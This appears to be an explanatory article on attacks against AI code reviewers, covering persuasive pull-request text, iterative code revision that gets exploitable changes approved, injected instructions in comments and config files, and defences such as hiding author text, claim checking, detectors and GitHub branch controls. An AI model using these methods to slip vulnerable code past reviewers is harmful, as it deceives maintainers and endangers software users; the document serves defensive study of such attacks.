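To check the exploit results, a researcher judged the approved versions and the genuine fixes without knowing which was which. Excluding two uncertain cases, 61 of 64 judgements agreed with the exploit results. This suggests that most of the successes are real vulnerabilities rather than artefacts of a badly adapted test.

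### Why 97% and 8.2% can both be right

By revising the text, Alexopoulos and colleagues got 97% of their changes approved. When Gong and colleagues tried the same general method on Sonnet 5, it worked in 8.2% of cases. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even though the first study had only 33 cases. The comparison is closest for Claude Code, which both teams tested.

| | Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code | Gong and colleagues' retest, Claude Code |
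|---|---|---|
| Model | The project's choice, by default Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Instructions | The project's own | Inspect every changed part and check that earlier concerns are resolved |
| Could the reviewer run code? | No | Yes |
| Could it see earlier rejections? | No | Yes |
| Reviews per vulnerability | Up to 11 | Up to 5 |
| Success means | Approval, as judged by two researchers | Approval of code with a working exploit |
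| Result | 17 of 17 | 13 of 159 |

The number of reviews is the obvious suspect, but it explains almost nothing here. Gong and colleagues note that all 17 successes in the earlier study came within four revisions, so five reviews would have been enough for every one of them. (The limit may have mattered more for CodeRabbit.)

The different definitions of success probably also explain little of the gap between 8% and 100%. Like a false comment, a new description doesn't affect whether an exploit works, so Gong and colleagues' check should have disqualified few approvals. The earlier study may have counted a few approvals of code that was no longer exploitable, but too few to account for the gap.

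The reviewers differed much more. Sonnet 5 is a newer model and could run the program to test a claim. It also saw its earlier objections and was told to check whether the author had resolved them. An attacker who changes only the description fails that check because the code the reviewer objected to is still there. In the earlier study, each review started afresh with only the latest version, as the second premise describes. I expect the record of objections and the instruction to check them explain much of the gap, but neither study varied them separately from the model and the tools.

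The persuasion also differed between the two studies. In the earlier study, the commit messages and code comments also argued for the change, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that these could contribute to the influence. The retest changed only the title and description, and it gave the attacking model different instructions. If the retest imitated the method less effectively, its success rate would be lower even against the same reviewer.

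Maintainers can compare their own reviewer with those in the two studies. A reviewer that uses an older model, only reads the code and sees only the latest version resembles the one in the first study, and its approval is weak evidence about a contributor who has had time to practise. A reviewer with a newer model, the ability to run code and the full history is much harder to persuade, but revised code still got past such a reviewer in about a fifth of cases. The history protects a project only against attempts made in public, because an attacker who rehearses on a private copy and submits only the final version leaves no earlier attempts for any reviewer to see.

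### Helpful feedback also helps attackers

A review that explains the problem is more useful to developers, but also to attackers. Gong and colleagues measured this by limiting what the attacker learned from each rejection. When the attacker saw only the verdict, code revision succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 11.9% of cases. The rate rose to 15.7% when the attacker also saw the location of the problem, and to 20.8% with the full explanation. Full feedback led to success on 14 vulnerabilities where the verdict alone had failed, and there were none where only the verdict-only attack succeeded. The two smaller increases could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the overall increase is statistically significant.

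Its size is open to question. The verdict-only test used 113 million tokens and the full-feedback test 826 million, although both supposedly covered the same 159 vulnerabilities and the less successful attacker should have needed more rounds. If the agent did less work when it had less information, some of the difference comes from effort. It is also odd that full feedback lost no cases to verdict-only feedback, when other pairs of runs disagreed so often. The researchers may have rerun only some of the cases, which would explain both oddities. If those were mainly cases that full feedback had already won, the comparison would exaggerate its value to attackers. The paper describes all the tests as complete, so this remains a guess. An explanation still plausibly helps, since it identifies the behaviour that the next version has to change.

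Explaining a rejection helps honest authors at least as much as it helps attackers. Gong and colleagues cite SWE-Review, a study in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had rightly rejected. The agents solved the original problem in 8% of cases when they saw only the verdict, and in 21% when they also saw an explanation.

Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding the location and explanation once a security problem appears. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 rejected pull requests contain one attack, and that the rates from the two studies apply. Withholding explanations from everyone would prevent about 0.09 successful attacks, while about 130 honest authors would fail to make a repair that an explanation would have made possible. The policy is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than about 1,500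 failed repairs, which might be true for a very widely used library but almost certainly isn't for most projects. The two studies measured different things, so the exact ratio means little, but attacks are rare enough that the ratio would be large with any plausible figures.

Withholding explanations only for security problems would affect fewer people, but these are the problems honest authors are least able to find alone. Many would give up or make a random change, and some of the flaws left in the code would be as dangerous as planted ones. An attacker who saw detailed comments suddenly replaced by a bare refusal would also know that the reviewer had found something related to security.

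Withholding explanations is useless if the attacker has a private copy of the reviewer, because the copy gives them in full. It makes most sense for companies that keep their review set-up private, where an attacker can learn only from the real reviewer. Even there, more than one in ten attacks succeeded when the attacker saw only the verdict.

A project can avoid part of the dilemma by sending the details of a security problem to the maintainers first. They can pass the details on to a contributor they know, or ask a stranger for a test that covers the whole problem before saying which line is wrong. Honest authors wait longer but still get help, and a person looks at the change before its author learns how to answer the objection. This takes up maintainers' time, which the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

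## How well technical defences work

Unlike withholding explanations from attackers, hiding the author's text from the model, giving the model more evidence, or making it verify what the author says can improve the review itself. Researchers have mostly tested these three defences on attacks that had already beaten an undefended reviewer. This makes every defence look more effective than it is, because some of those attacks would have failed on a second try even without a defence.

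### Hiding the author's text

One defence is to delete persuasive text before the AI reviewer reads the change. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the 32 attacks that had won approval with tailored text. When they blanked the description, the reviewers rejected 16 of the attacks. Removing the commit messages and code comments as well led the reviewers to reject 12 of the remaining 16.

The last four changes had passed without any persuasion, so there was no reason to expect hiding text to stop them. Claude Code approved one, which reopened a flaw that matters only in a configuration the project advises against. The other three passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit's software, which the researchers reported privately. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in all five repeat reviews.

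| Text hidden from the reviewer | Not rejected by Claude Code (of 17) | Not rejected by CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Hiding only the description may not have helped CodeRabbit. It stopped approving 6 of the 15 attacks (40%), but it also failed to approve about a third of the time when the researchers repeated the reviews with all the text in place. Claude Code stopped approving 13 of 17 attacks (76%), compared with about a quarter in the repeated reviews, so hiding the description probably did help there. The counts of 6 and 13 include unclear verdicts, which the table treats as not rejected. Hiding all three kinds of text clearly worked for both.

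One attack got past CodeRabbit because of its comments alone and another because of its commit message, so a project that hides only some of the text from the reviewer may leave the persuasive part visible. Comments can also mislead the reviewer's tools. In one case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a safeguard that the program didn't contain and found it mentioned in a comment. A search that skips comments would avoid this mistake without hiding anything from the model.

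Nobody has measured how hiding a change's description from the reviewer affects honest contributors. The description says which bug the change is meant to fix, and without it the reviewer has to infer what the code should do. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed text only from successful attacks, so their results don't show how many good changes a reviewer would reject, or how many accidental bugs it would miss, without the description.

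### Why removing comments looked harmful

Thornton provides some evidence on that cost. He tested four defences with four of the commercial models, using programs with misleading comments.

| Defence | Flaws detected | Previously missed flaws recovered (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | – |
| Remove the comments | 93.2% | 17 |
| Review with and without comments, and combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 |
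| Add static analysis findings | 96.9% | 27 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 |

The warnings did not help the models find any of the flaws they had missed, yet detection appears to be 2.6 points higher with the warnings than without any defence. This is probably because the defended models were tested on easier programs. Thornton's percentages are consistent with 290 reviews per model for each defence, against about 100 for the baseline. He would get 290 by including the three elaborate kinds of comment, which he had added only to 30 programs that were already easy for the models.

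The warnings did not help the models catch any vulnerabilities they had missed, so the 95.1% detection rate with warnings is a fairer baseline than 92.5%. Against that baseline, adding static analysis findings raised detection by about two percentage points, and removing comments lowered it by about two. The drop from removing comments was nearly four points for DeepSeek Chat, almost three for Perplexity Sonar Pro, one for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. This supports Thornton's view that weaker models rely more on comments, although the 290 reviews cover only 100 different programs, so a few programs could account for the whole difference.

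The two studies don't really conflict, because they removed different kinds of text. Thornton's fixed comments had barely fooled the models, so removing them could help only a little and risked losing useful context. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed text that an attacker had tailored until it worked, so removing it could help more.

A project can get the benefits of reviewing a change both with and without the author's text by running both reviews and stopping the merge if either finds a security problem. Thornton's combined review works this way, at twice the price of a single review. However, any second review will catch some extra flaws and raise some extra false alarms, and Thornton didn't measure false alarms.

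### Telling the model to distrust the text

Leaving the text in place and instructing the model not to trust it takes almost no effort. Thornton tried telling the models to treat all comments as untrusted and to judge only the code. With the ordinary instructions, the main attack had led the commercial models to miss 14 flaws that they found in bare code. With the sceptical instructions, they missed 4. They missed 10 with a third set of instructions, which prescribed a step-by-step method for tracing data through the program. Thornton thinks the fixed method made the models less likely to notice problems that it didn't cover, such as race conditions.

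Instructions did much worse against stronger attacks. Shahriar and colleagues found that standard instructions, such as asking the model to ignore everything except the code, failed to stop their forged metadata. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that isolating the detector or cleaning its input defended against their adaptive comments substantially better than instructions did.

This is to be expected because a warning, like the ranking of instructions, works only if the model applies it correctly to text it has already read. Deleting the text doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

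### Adding static analysis findings

Thornton's most successful defence gave the model the results of a static analysis scan and asked it to verify them. The model then had to check a particular line for a particular flaw, rather than search the whole program for any flaw.

The 96.9% detection rate comes from unusually favourable conditions, because every program contained a flaw that static analysis could find. The experiment therefore shows how often a model confirms a correct static analysis warning. A model that agreed with every warning would have scored 100% but been useless on a real project where many warnings are wrong.

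Real scanners also miss flaws. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on 21 harmful pull requests of a kind its rules were supposed to cover. It found none of the planted vulnerabilities and raised one unrelated alarm. Many of the flaws in their collection are missing permission checks, which leave no suspicious line for a fixed rule to match.

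A scan that finds nothing can make an AI reviewer miss more flaws. In the study by Shahriar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected fewer flaws when told that an earlier scan had marked the code as safe. A project could therefore pass the scanner's warnings to the AI reviewer but not mention the scan when there are none. This wouldn't help when the warnings are wrong, but it would avoid presenting a lack of findings as evidence that the code is safe.

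### Stronger reviewers against revised code

Hiding text doesn't help against an attacker who changes the code, so Gong and colleagues reran the 33 code-revision attacks that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, this time against five modified reviewers. As before, the attacker had up to five reviews, received full explanations and could edit only the code.

| Reviewer | What it did differently | First submissions rejected (of 33) | Attacks stopped after five rounds (of 33) | Cost |
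|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 23 | 0, because of how the team chose the cases | $12 |
| Stronger model | Used Claude Fable 5.1 instead of Sonnet 5 | 26 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis | Scanned changed files and withheld approval until confirmed findings were resolved | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Recheck everything | Inspected the whole diff again in each round | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Root cause | Checked whether the revision prevented the underlying security violation | 26 | 23 | $52 |
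| Supplied exploit | Ran a known exploit before approving | 30 | 29 | $73 |

The costs are totals for all 33 attacks. Checking the root cause cost about $1.60 per attack, compared with 36 cents for the default review. The stronger model used about half as many tokens as the root-cause reviewer but cost nearly twice as much and stopped fewer attacks, so improving the reviewer's questions was better value here than using a stronger model.

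Rejecting the first submission did not reliably stop the attack. The reviewer that rechecked everything rejected 28 first submissions but later approved revised versions of six. The static analysis reviewer rejected only 22, fewer than the default reviewer, but later approved revised versions of only two.

#### How much of the gain is luck

The default reviewer scores zero because the team selected these 33 attacks for having beaten it and didn't run it on them again. A second run would probably have stopped some of them. In the same study, nine of the 33 failed against the same reviewer when the attacker could also edit the description, and 16 failed when the attacker could also reply to comments.

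If a plain rerun would stop between 9 and 16 attacks, the stronger model, which stopped 18, and the static analysis reviewer, which stopped 20, may not be much of an improvement. Root-cause checking, with 23, probably did help. Only the supplied exploit, with 29, is clearly beyond what luck could explain. Gong and colleagues could check this by running the default reviewer on the same attacks a few more times, at about $12 a run.

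The modified reviewers were not tested on the 126 vulnerabilities for which the attack had failed. If the root-cause reviewer stopped all of those attacks too, the attacker's overall success rate would fall from 20.8% to 6.3%. Some would probably get through, since verdicts can change from rejection to approval as well as the reverse.

Much of the benefit of combining defences may also come from reviewing the change several times rather than from using different methods. The four reviewers without a supplied exploit together stopped 30 of the 33 attacks, which suggests that they notice different things. But four plain reruns would together stop about 24 to 31 attacks if each independently stopped 9 to 16.

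#### Why the supplied exploit is an upper bound

The best reviewer in the table had information that no ordinary reviewer has. Writing an exploit requires knowing which flaw the change contains, which is what the review is supposed to find out. Gong and colleagues therefore call this reviewer an idealised reference. It shows roughly how well a reviewer could do if it always knew what to test.

Projects can check for old flaws by keeping a test for each vulnerability they have fixed and running those tests on every pull request. This would work well against attackers who undo past fixes, as the attackers in most of these studies do. The project has to run its own copy of the tests, since the submitter could change the copy in the pull request. A vulnerability that nobody has seen before would have no test.

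Even with the exploit, the reviewer approved four harmful changes. It failed to test some routes or types of input, used a substitute test that covered a different flaw, or lacked software that the exploit needed. An exploit that no longer works proves only that one route to the flaw is closed. The reviewer approved one repair despite noticing that it protected only ordinary web addresses and that other types of address still behaved dangerously. Only the stronger model stopped that attack.

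The root-cause reviewer failed when it misidentified the cause. It approved one program after checking that an attacker couldn't tamper with certain shared data, but the actual flaw was a runaway loop of function calls, and the approved version still crashed. It did better on a slow text-matching rule, where it timed the revised rule on a difficult input and found it was still too slow. The default reviewer had not taken this measurement in a similar case.

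#### Genuine fixes

A defence could stop every attack by rejecting every change. To check for this, Gong and colleagues gave all six reviewers the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, and all 198 reviews ended in approval. Real fixes are a demanding test because they change the same sensitive code as the attacks. But with only 33 fixes, any one reviewer could still wrongly reject up to about 10% of such changes. The models may also have seen the published fixes in training, and the test did not include ordinary new features.

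### Checking what the author claims

Deleting a pull request's description removes true statements along with false ones. The alternative is to keep everything the submitter says but treat it as a claim that needs evidence. Chen and colleagues built a reviewer called PRGuard that does this. It treats everything in the pull request as untrusted, including descriptions, comments, documentation and new tests, and requires evidence from how the code works, including the parts of the project that the submitter hasn't changed. A new test proves little on its own, because it may contain the same false assumption as the new code.

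PRGuard separates the work into stages:

1. Ordinary software collects related code, such as the functions that call the changed code and similar functions that contain a security check.
2. A model describes what the change does, and records anything the code doesn't establish as unknown.
3. The system looks up further code, guided partly by notes from 14 earlier cases, and the model proposes specific vulnerabilities.
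4. In a separate step, the model tests each proposal against the code.
5. A fixed rule sets the verdict. An established vulnerability blocks the change, an incomplete case leads to a comment, and otherwise PRGuard approves.

A false claim that another component checks the input should fail at the fourth stage, because the reviewer would have to find that check in the code.

#### Right verdict, wrong reason

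Chen and colleagues also measured whether a reviewer that blocks a harmful change identifies the right problem. In one case, the change let a user resume another project's saved work by supplying its identifier. CodeRabbit blocked the change, but flagged how the program displayed secrets on screen. An honest author would have fixed the display and left the real flaw in place. An attacker like the one in Gong and colleagues' study could make the same fix and resubmit the change.

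Across 31 harmful pull requests, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the real vulnerability in only 16. PRGuard, using a model from DeepSeek, blocked 22 and identified the vulnerability in 22. The advantage for claim checking is less clear when the cases are separated by origin. An earlier version of PRGuard, with a different model, had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the comparison.

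| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 found by PRGuard | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

The two reviewers identified the same number of flaws in the other 19 cases, so PRGuard's entire advantage comes from the 12 cases it helped select. Nine of those 12 involved missing checks. PRGuard may be better at finding missing checks, or it may only have found again the kind of flaw it had found before. Testing both reviewers on new missing-check cases, collected without PRGuard, would show which explanation is right.

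Better evidence for the method comes from a comparison that gave the same models different amounts of help. With only the diff, GPT-5.5 blocked 1 of 12 changes that lacked a necessary check, and the DeepSeek model blocked none. With the full PRGuard process, they blocked 6 and 5. At least half of the changes still got through with each model, and the process differs from a plain review in too many ways to say which part helped. A coding agent that could search the whole project blocked the change in four of six reviews where the evidence lay in similar but unconnected code, but it never identified the actual flaw, so access to the whole project was apparently not enough.

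#### Cost and stability

The median PRGuard review took between 79 and 167 seconds, depending on the model and the set of cases, compared with under 30 seconds for a typical Copilot review. PRGuard wrongly blocked 5 of 50 repaired changes with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 50 with the DeepSeek model. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 reviews of harmful changes, GPT-5.5 switched between blocking and not blocking in 18% of them, and DeepSeek in 25%, so an attacker could get some blocked changes through by resubmitting them.

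The study also didn't include any attempts to deceive PRGuard. It didn't vary the descriptions or let an attacker revise them, so it can't show how well claim checking resists false claims. Chen and colleagues warn that injected instructions could still distort the model's first description of the change, which guides much of the later search. A direct test would give PRGuard the same harmful diffs with each of the 15 persuasive descriptions that Melo and colleagues used.

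### Attacks designed against the defence

Attackers can soon practise against a published defence, but most of these results come from attackers who didn't know what defence they faced. Thornton chose the comments in advance. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, the attacker tailored its text to a reviewer that could read it, and couldn't try another approach after the researchers removed the text.

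This matters less for removing text than for the other defences, because rewording can't help an attacker if the model never receives the words. The attacker has to switch to something the reviewer still sees, especially the code.

In Gong and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that could revise only the code beat Sonnet 5 about half as often as one that could also edit the description and reply to comments. Removing descriptions and replies before the reviewer sees them might therefore roughly halve the success rate of even an adaptive attacker. Revising the code alone still worked in about a fifth of cases, so a project shouldn't rely only on removing text.

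Their test of the modified reviewers partly answers the objection, because the attacker could read each reviewer's complaints and respond to them. Ten attacks still beat the root-cause reviewer and 13 beat the static analysis reviewer. All of them succeeded within three rounds, so the last two rounds produced no more successes. But the attacker used the method developed against the default reviewer, and the researchers didn't test the modified reviewers against the more successful attacker, which could also edit descriptions and reply. The catch rates would therefore probably be lower against an attacker who prepares for a particular defence.

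An attacker who knows that a project uses a public scanner can run it on a malicious change before submitting, and can also test the change against a published set of root-cause instructions. The project's private tests are harder to prepare for, but they help only if they cover the flaw.

### When almost every pull request is honest

A defence that does well on a benchmark can still be useless in practice, because benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real projects do. Suppose that 100 of every million pull requests are malicious, and that a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. It will flag 80 attacks and 9,999 legitimate pull requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. It will also miss 20 attacks.

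| Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 80 | 300 | 21% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching nearly every attack barely changes it. The figure of 100 per million is invented because nobody knows the true rate, but any realistic rate would lead to the same conclusion. None of the tests by Gong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues or Thornton included enough harmless changes to distinguish a 1% false alarm rate from a 0.03% rate.

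A larger share of warnings would be correct if the reviewer searched for all vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. If one pull request in 100 contained an accidental vulnerability, the same 80% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would produce 8,000 useful warnings and 9,900 false ones. A reviewer can therefore be decent at finding bugs but very poor at detecting attackers, so maintainers shouldn't treat its warnings as accusations.

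#### Datadog's detector

The monitoring company Datadog has published the most detailed account of a detector in daily use. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe a system that checks nearly 10,000 of the company's pull requests a week for malicious code. An early prototype raised false alarms on more than 10% of changes, or about 1,000 a week at that volume. Six months later, the company put the rate at 0.03%, or about three a week, which is few enough for a security team to investigate properly. Datadog sells the detector to customers, so it has an interest in reporting good figures.

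The 0.03% false alarm rate can't come from the test set that the article describes, which had only hundreds of pull requests. Even one false alarm among 999 would be 0.1%. The figure more likely comes from daily use, where the security team spent months sorting real alarms from false ones. That is a good way to count false alarms, but it works poorly for misses because nobody investigates the changes that the detector passes.

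Lamb and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate, but their other figures imply one. They report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes flagged and the share of harmless ones passed. If the detector passes 99.97% of harmless changes, it must flag at least 87% of malicious ones. Their overall accuracy suggests that only about one test case in 20 was malicious, so the detection rate is based on a few dozen examples.

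Most of the improvement came from better examples and from listing known false alarms in the model's instructions. The team also excluded patterns it considered safe, such as demonstration environments and certain tests. Exclusions like these are hard to avoid at this scale. But the XZ backdoor was in test files, so a project needs another check on what it excludes.

Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a later version with two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a more capable agent investigates the suspicious ones by reading further files, looking up dependencies and checking the contributor's history. On 690 test changes, the second stage reduced false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. Even if all 690 changes had been harmless and none had raised a false alarm, the true false alarm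 rate could still be about 0.5%, so this test can't confirm the 0.03% either.

The second-stage investigator examines only the changes that the cheap first-stage model flags, so it can dismiss alarms but can't catch attacks the first stage missed. The team therefore had to make the first stage flag more changes. Checking the contributor's history works best against new accounts and would be much less useful against a stolen account or a patient attacker like Jia Tan.

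Datadog's detector also performs a different task from most reviewers in this field. Its published successes involve code that steals credentials or downloads and runs a program from an unknown source. Honest contributors almost never submit such code, so a low false alarm rate is achievable. But many honest contributors forget permission checks, and a detector for deliberately planted flaws would have to distinguish those flaws from honest mistakes. Datadog's figures give no evidence that its detector can do this.

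#### A correct alarm that came too late

In February 2026, an attacker who claimed to be an AI agent submitted two malicious pull requests to one of Datadog's public projects. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the first arrived at 5:26:25 in the morning. Seventeen seconds later, the project's automation ran the attacker's command, which failed. The detector raised an alert 16 seconds after that.

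Eighteen minutes later, the attacker tried again. The detector flagged the second pull request too, but the automation had already run the new command, within 15 seconds of the pull request's arrival. This time the command worked, and the attacker used it to make a harmless file change on a side branch. Datadog's restrictions on what the automation could do kept the attacker away from the main version and from important secrets.

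The detector flagged both attempts correctly and quickly, but the project's automation didn't wait for its results, and the first alert didn't stop the second attempt. A detector can prevent this kind of attack only if the automation holds a stranger's code until the check has finished.

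## Limiting what a mistaken approval can do

A mistaken approval may do little harm if other controls can still keep the malicious change from reaching users. Most of these controls are settings that ordinary software enforces, so a persuasive description of the change has no effect on them. But each control deals with only one kind of failure, and some are weaker by default than maintainers may expect.

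### Approval by a person

On GitHub, an administrator can protect the main branch so that changes enter it only through pull requests with a set number of approvals. If at least one approval has to come from a person, fooling the AI reviewer is not enough to get a malicious change merged. Projects now have to check that their settings require a person's approval, because an administrator can allow Copilot's approval to count towards the set number. They can leave that feature off, or use GitHub's required reviewer rule to demand approvals from named teams.

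SLSA is a widely used set of security levels for software supply chains. At the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, so that nobody can change the software alone. An AI reviewer isn't a person, so a change that one maintainer writes and only Copilot approves would not meet this level.

Required approval doesn't help if the person approves without reading the change. It may not stop a malicious administrator or someone who has hijacked an administrator's account either. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the restrictions don't apply to administrators unless the project turns on a further setting.

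Some projects run the AI reviewer as a required check instead of an approver. GitHub accepts a required check if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a change passes the check even if the reviewer skips it or reports "neutral" because the model returned nothing usable. Anyone with write access can also set a check's status by hand, unless the project specifies which app the result must come from.

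### Named owners for sensitive files

A project can assign people or teams as owners of particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to them. A change to the login code, for example, then can't go through on the approval of an AI reviewer alone, or of a colleague who doesn't know that code. This rule is well suited to the files that Copilot skips, such as package lists, and to build scripts and the AI reviewer's own instructions.

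GitHub reads the list of owners from the branch that a pull request would merge into, so a submitter can't remove an owner in the same pull request. But a change to the list takes effect once someone merges it, so GitHub's *About code owners* advises giving the list itself an owner. Mistakes in the list can also go unnoticed. GitHub skips a line with a syntax error, assigns nobody if the named user doesn't exist, and lets a later line override an earlier one. A maintainer who misspells a colleague's name may believe a file has an owner when it has none.

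One owner's approval is enough, even if the list names five people. The required reviewer rule can require more than one approval. Neither control protects files that nobody thought were sensitive, and few people would have listed the XZ test files as sensitive.

### Cancelling approvals after new commits

An author can get a harmless version approved and then add something harmful before the merge. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, calls this a just-in-time attack in its guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*. The remedy is a setting that cancels existing approvals when the diff changes. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval after new commits, but it cancels people's approvals only if the project turns on the setting.

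Under a milder GitHub rule, someone other than the last person to push a commit must approve the latest version. Older approvals remain valid, which saves work on pull requests with many reviewers. GitHub says cancelling old approvals is safer for projects worried about someone adding code to an approved pull request.

Cancellation doesn't stop an attack that was in the first version. It also doesn't stop the attacker in Gong and colleagues' experiments, who submitted every revision openly and got the reviewer to approve the last one. Under this rule, correcting a typo can also send a pull request back for another approval, and a person who has to approve the same change four times may read it less carefully each time.

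### Code from strangers

A project's automation may run a submitter's code before anyone has reviewed it. GitHub can hold the automation for a pull request from outside the project until a maintainer approves the run, and its *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to look especially at changes to the files that define the automation. Holding the run would stop an attack like the one on Amazon Q, where the build leaked the token, if the maintainer noticed the suspicious code. It doesn't stop a flaw that does nothing until the program is in use.

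The automation's permissions matter as much as when it runs. With GitHub's ordinary trigger, pull_request, a stranger's code gets read-only access and no secrets. A more powerful trigger, pull_request_target, gives the automation the project's own secrets and permissions, and is meant for jobs such as labelling pull requests. It is safe as long as only the project's code runs. Programmers often use it to run a stranger's code anyway, because they want to test the change with access to a private system.

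GitHub has spent much of 2026 making this mistake harder:

- In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard component that fetches a project's code, so that it refuses the most common unsafe uses.
- The same month, GitHub (2026) described rules on who may start automation. Previously, everyone who could write to a repository could also run its jobs.
- GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* gives 2 December 2026 as the date for enforcing a default block on the powerful trigger. The block covers public repositories that haven't set a policy of their own, and leaves out private ones.

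The new component doesn't cover code that a project fetches in other ways. GitHub also automatically holds runs that look suspicious, but TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes stolen developer credentials as a continuing danger. These rules don't treat someone using a trusted person's credentials as a stranger.

### Permissions for the reviewer

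An AI reviewer reads text from strangers, so it should have access to as little as possible that an attacker would want. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the component that runs Claude Code in GitHub Actions could expose secrets when the agent processed untrusted text. The component kept secrets away from the commands that the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool didn't have the same protection. Keeping secrets off the machine is safer than restricting each tool separately, because a single overlooked tool can leak them.

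A reviewer needs at least a key to use the model and a way to post its comments. A project can split the work so that one job reads the pull request without permission to change anything, and a second job posts the result. The second job has to treat the first one's output as untrusted, because a hijacked reviewer could have written it.

The most capable reviewers in Gong and colleagues' study could run code, which helped them test an author's claims but would also let an attacker do more with a hijacked reviewer. Such a reviewer should run on a temporary machine that the project discards afterwards. GitHub warns that machines a project supplies may not be clean between jobs, and that on some projects anyone able to open a pull request could compromise them. Copilot's reviews have run behind a firewall by default since July 2026, but GitHub (2026) notes that the firewall doesn't work on machines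 the project supplies.

None of this corrects a wrong verdict. If the reviewer's approval counts towards a merge, the ability to approve is itself a powerful permission, and in most of the studies above the attacker wanted only an approval.

### Instructions from the protected branch

If the reviewer reads its instructions from the protected branch, a submitter can't change them without first getting a change approved.

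Two vendors have moved in opposite directions on whether an agent's configuration should come from the submitter's branch or the protected branch. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw in older versions of the Claude Code component, which loaded some of the agent's settings from the submitter's branch, so a malicious pull request could run code and steal secrets. The fixed version restores those settings from the protected branch before the agent starts. Copilot used to read its review instructions from the protected branch, but in July GitHub switched to the submitter's branch. The same update added several more file names that Copilot treats as instructions.

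The Claude Code case is more severe because its settings could start programs, while Copilot's instruction files only supply text to the model. But text alone was enough to distort Claude's review in the GitInject experiments, so a project that uses Copilot has good reason to assign an owner to every instruction file.

Protected instructions don't stop a false claim in the description, and they don't stop bad instructions that someone merged last month.

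### Verified identity

A cryptographic signature shows that a commit came from the holder of a particular key, and a project can refuse unsigned commits on its protected branch. Requiring signatures would have exposed the use of someone else's name in Manifold Security's test.

A signature doesn't show who the signer is or whether they are honest. Jia Tan could have signed every commit with the same key for two years, and all the signatures would have been valid. Verified identity is most useful for deciding which rules apply to a pull request, such as whether its automation has to wait.

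### Builds that others can reproduce

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent builders can then compare results, which could have exposed the SolarWinds attack.

Making builds reproducible is tedious, because ordinary builds often record the time or a folder name, and any such detail makes the resulting files differ. Many projects settle for provenance, a signed record of where and from what source a build service made the file. SLSA has a separate set of levels for this, and its specification recommends formats for the record. Provenance is easier to produce, but users have to trust the build service that issued it.

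Rebuilding would not necessarily have caught the XZ backdoor, because two honest builders who started from the release package would have produced the same backdoored library. The comparison has to start from the repository and include the release package.

Reproducible builds make sure that the code users run is the code people reviewed. But they also can't correct a mistaken approval, since every faithful rebuild of a flawed program contains the flaw.

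### When the second reviewer relies on the first

Human review is the only one of these controls that can catch a flaw the AI reviewer missed. It adds less if the person and the AI miss the same things.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes, a human reviewer misses 30%, and either can stop a merge. If their errors are independent, 6% of harmful changes get past both (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). If the human reviewer misses everything the AI misses, 20% get past both. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful changes in each case.

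| Who catches the change | Independent errors | Person misses everything the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 700 |
| Only the AI | 240 | 100 |
| Only the person | 140 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 200 |

In both columns, the person misses 300 changes and the AI misses 200, so a project can't find out which column applies to it by measuring each reviewer separately. It would have to give both reviewers the same flawed changes and count how many both miss.

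The AI and the human reviewer are likely to miss some of the same changes. Both may skip the same files, and a description that persuades one may persuade the other. The person may also read the AI's verdict first and review less carefully, which would raise their miss rate above 30% for the changes the AI wrongly approved.

#### Do people defer to AI reviews?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2025), which recorded 29 experts for a total of over 50 hours as they reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who started from an AI review accepted most of the issues it raised and tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than the other experts but did not find more of the serious ones, and they didn't save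 any time.

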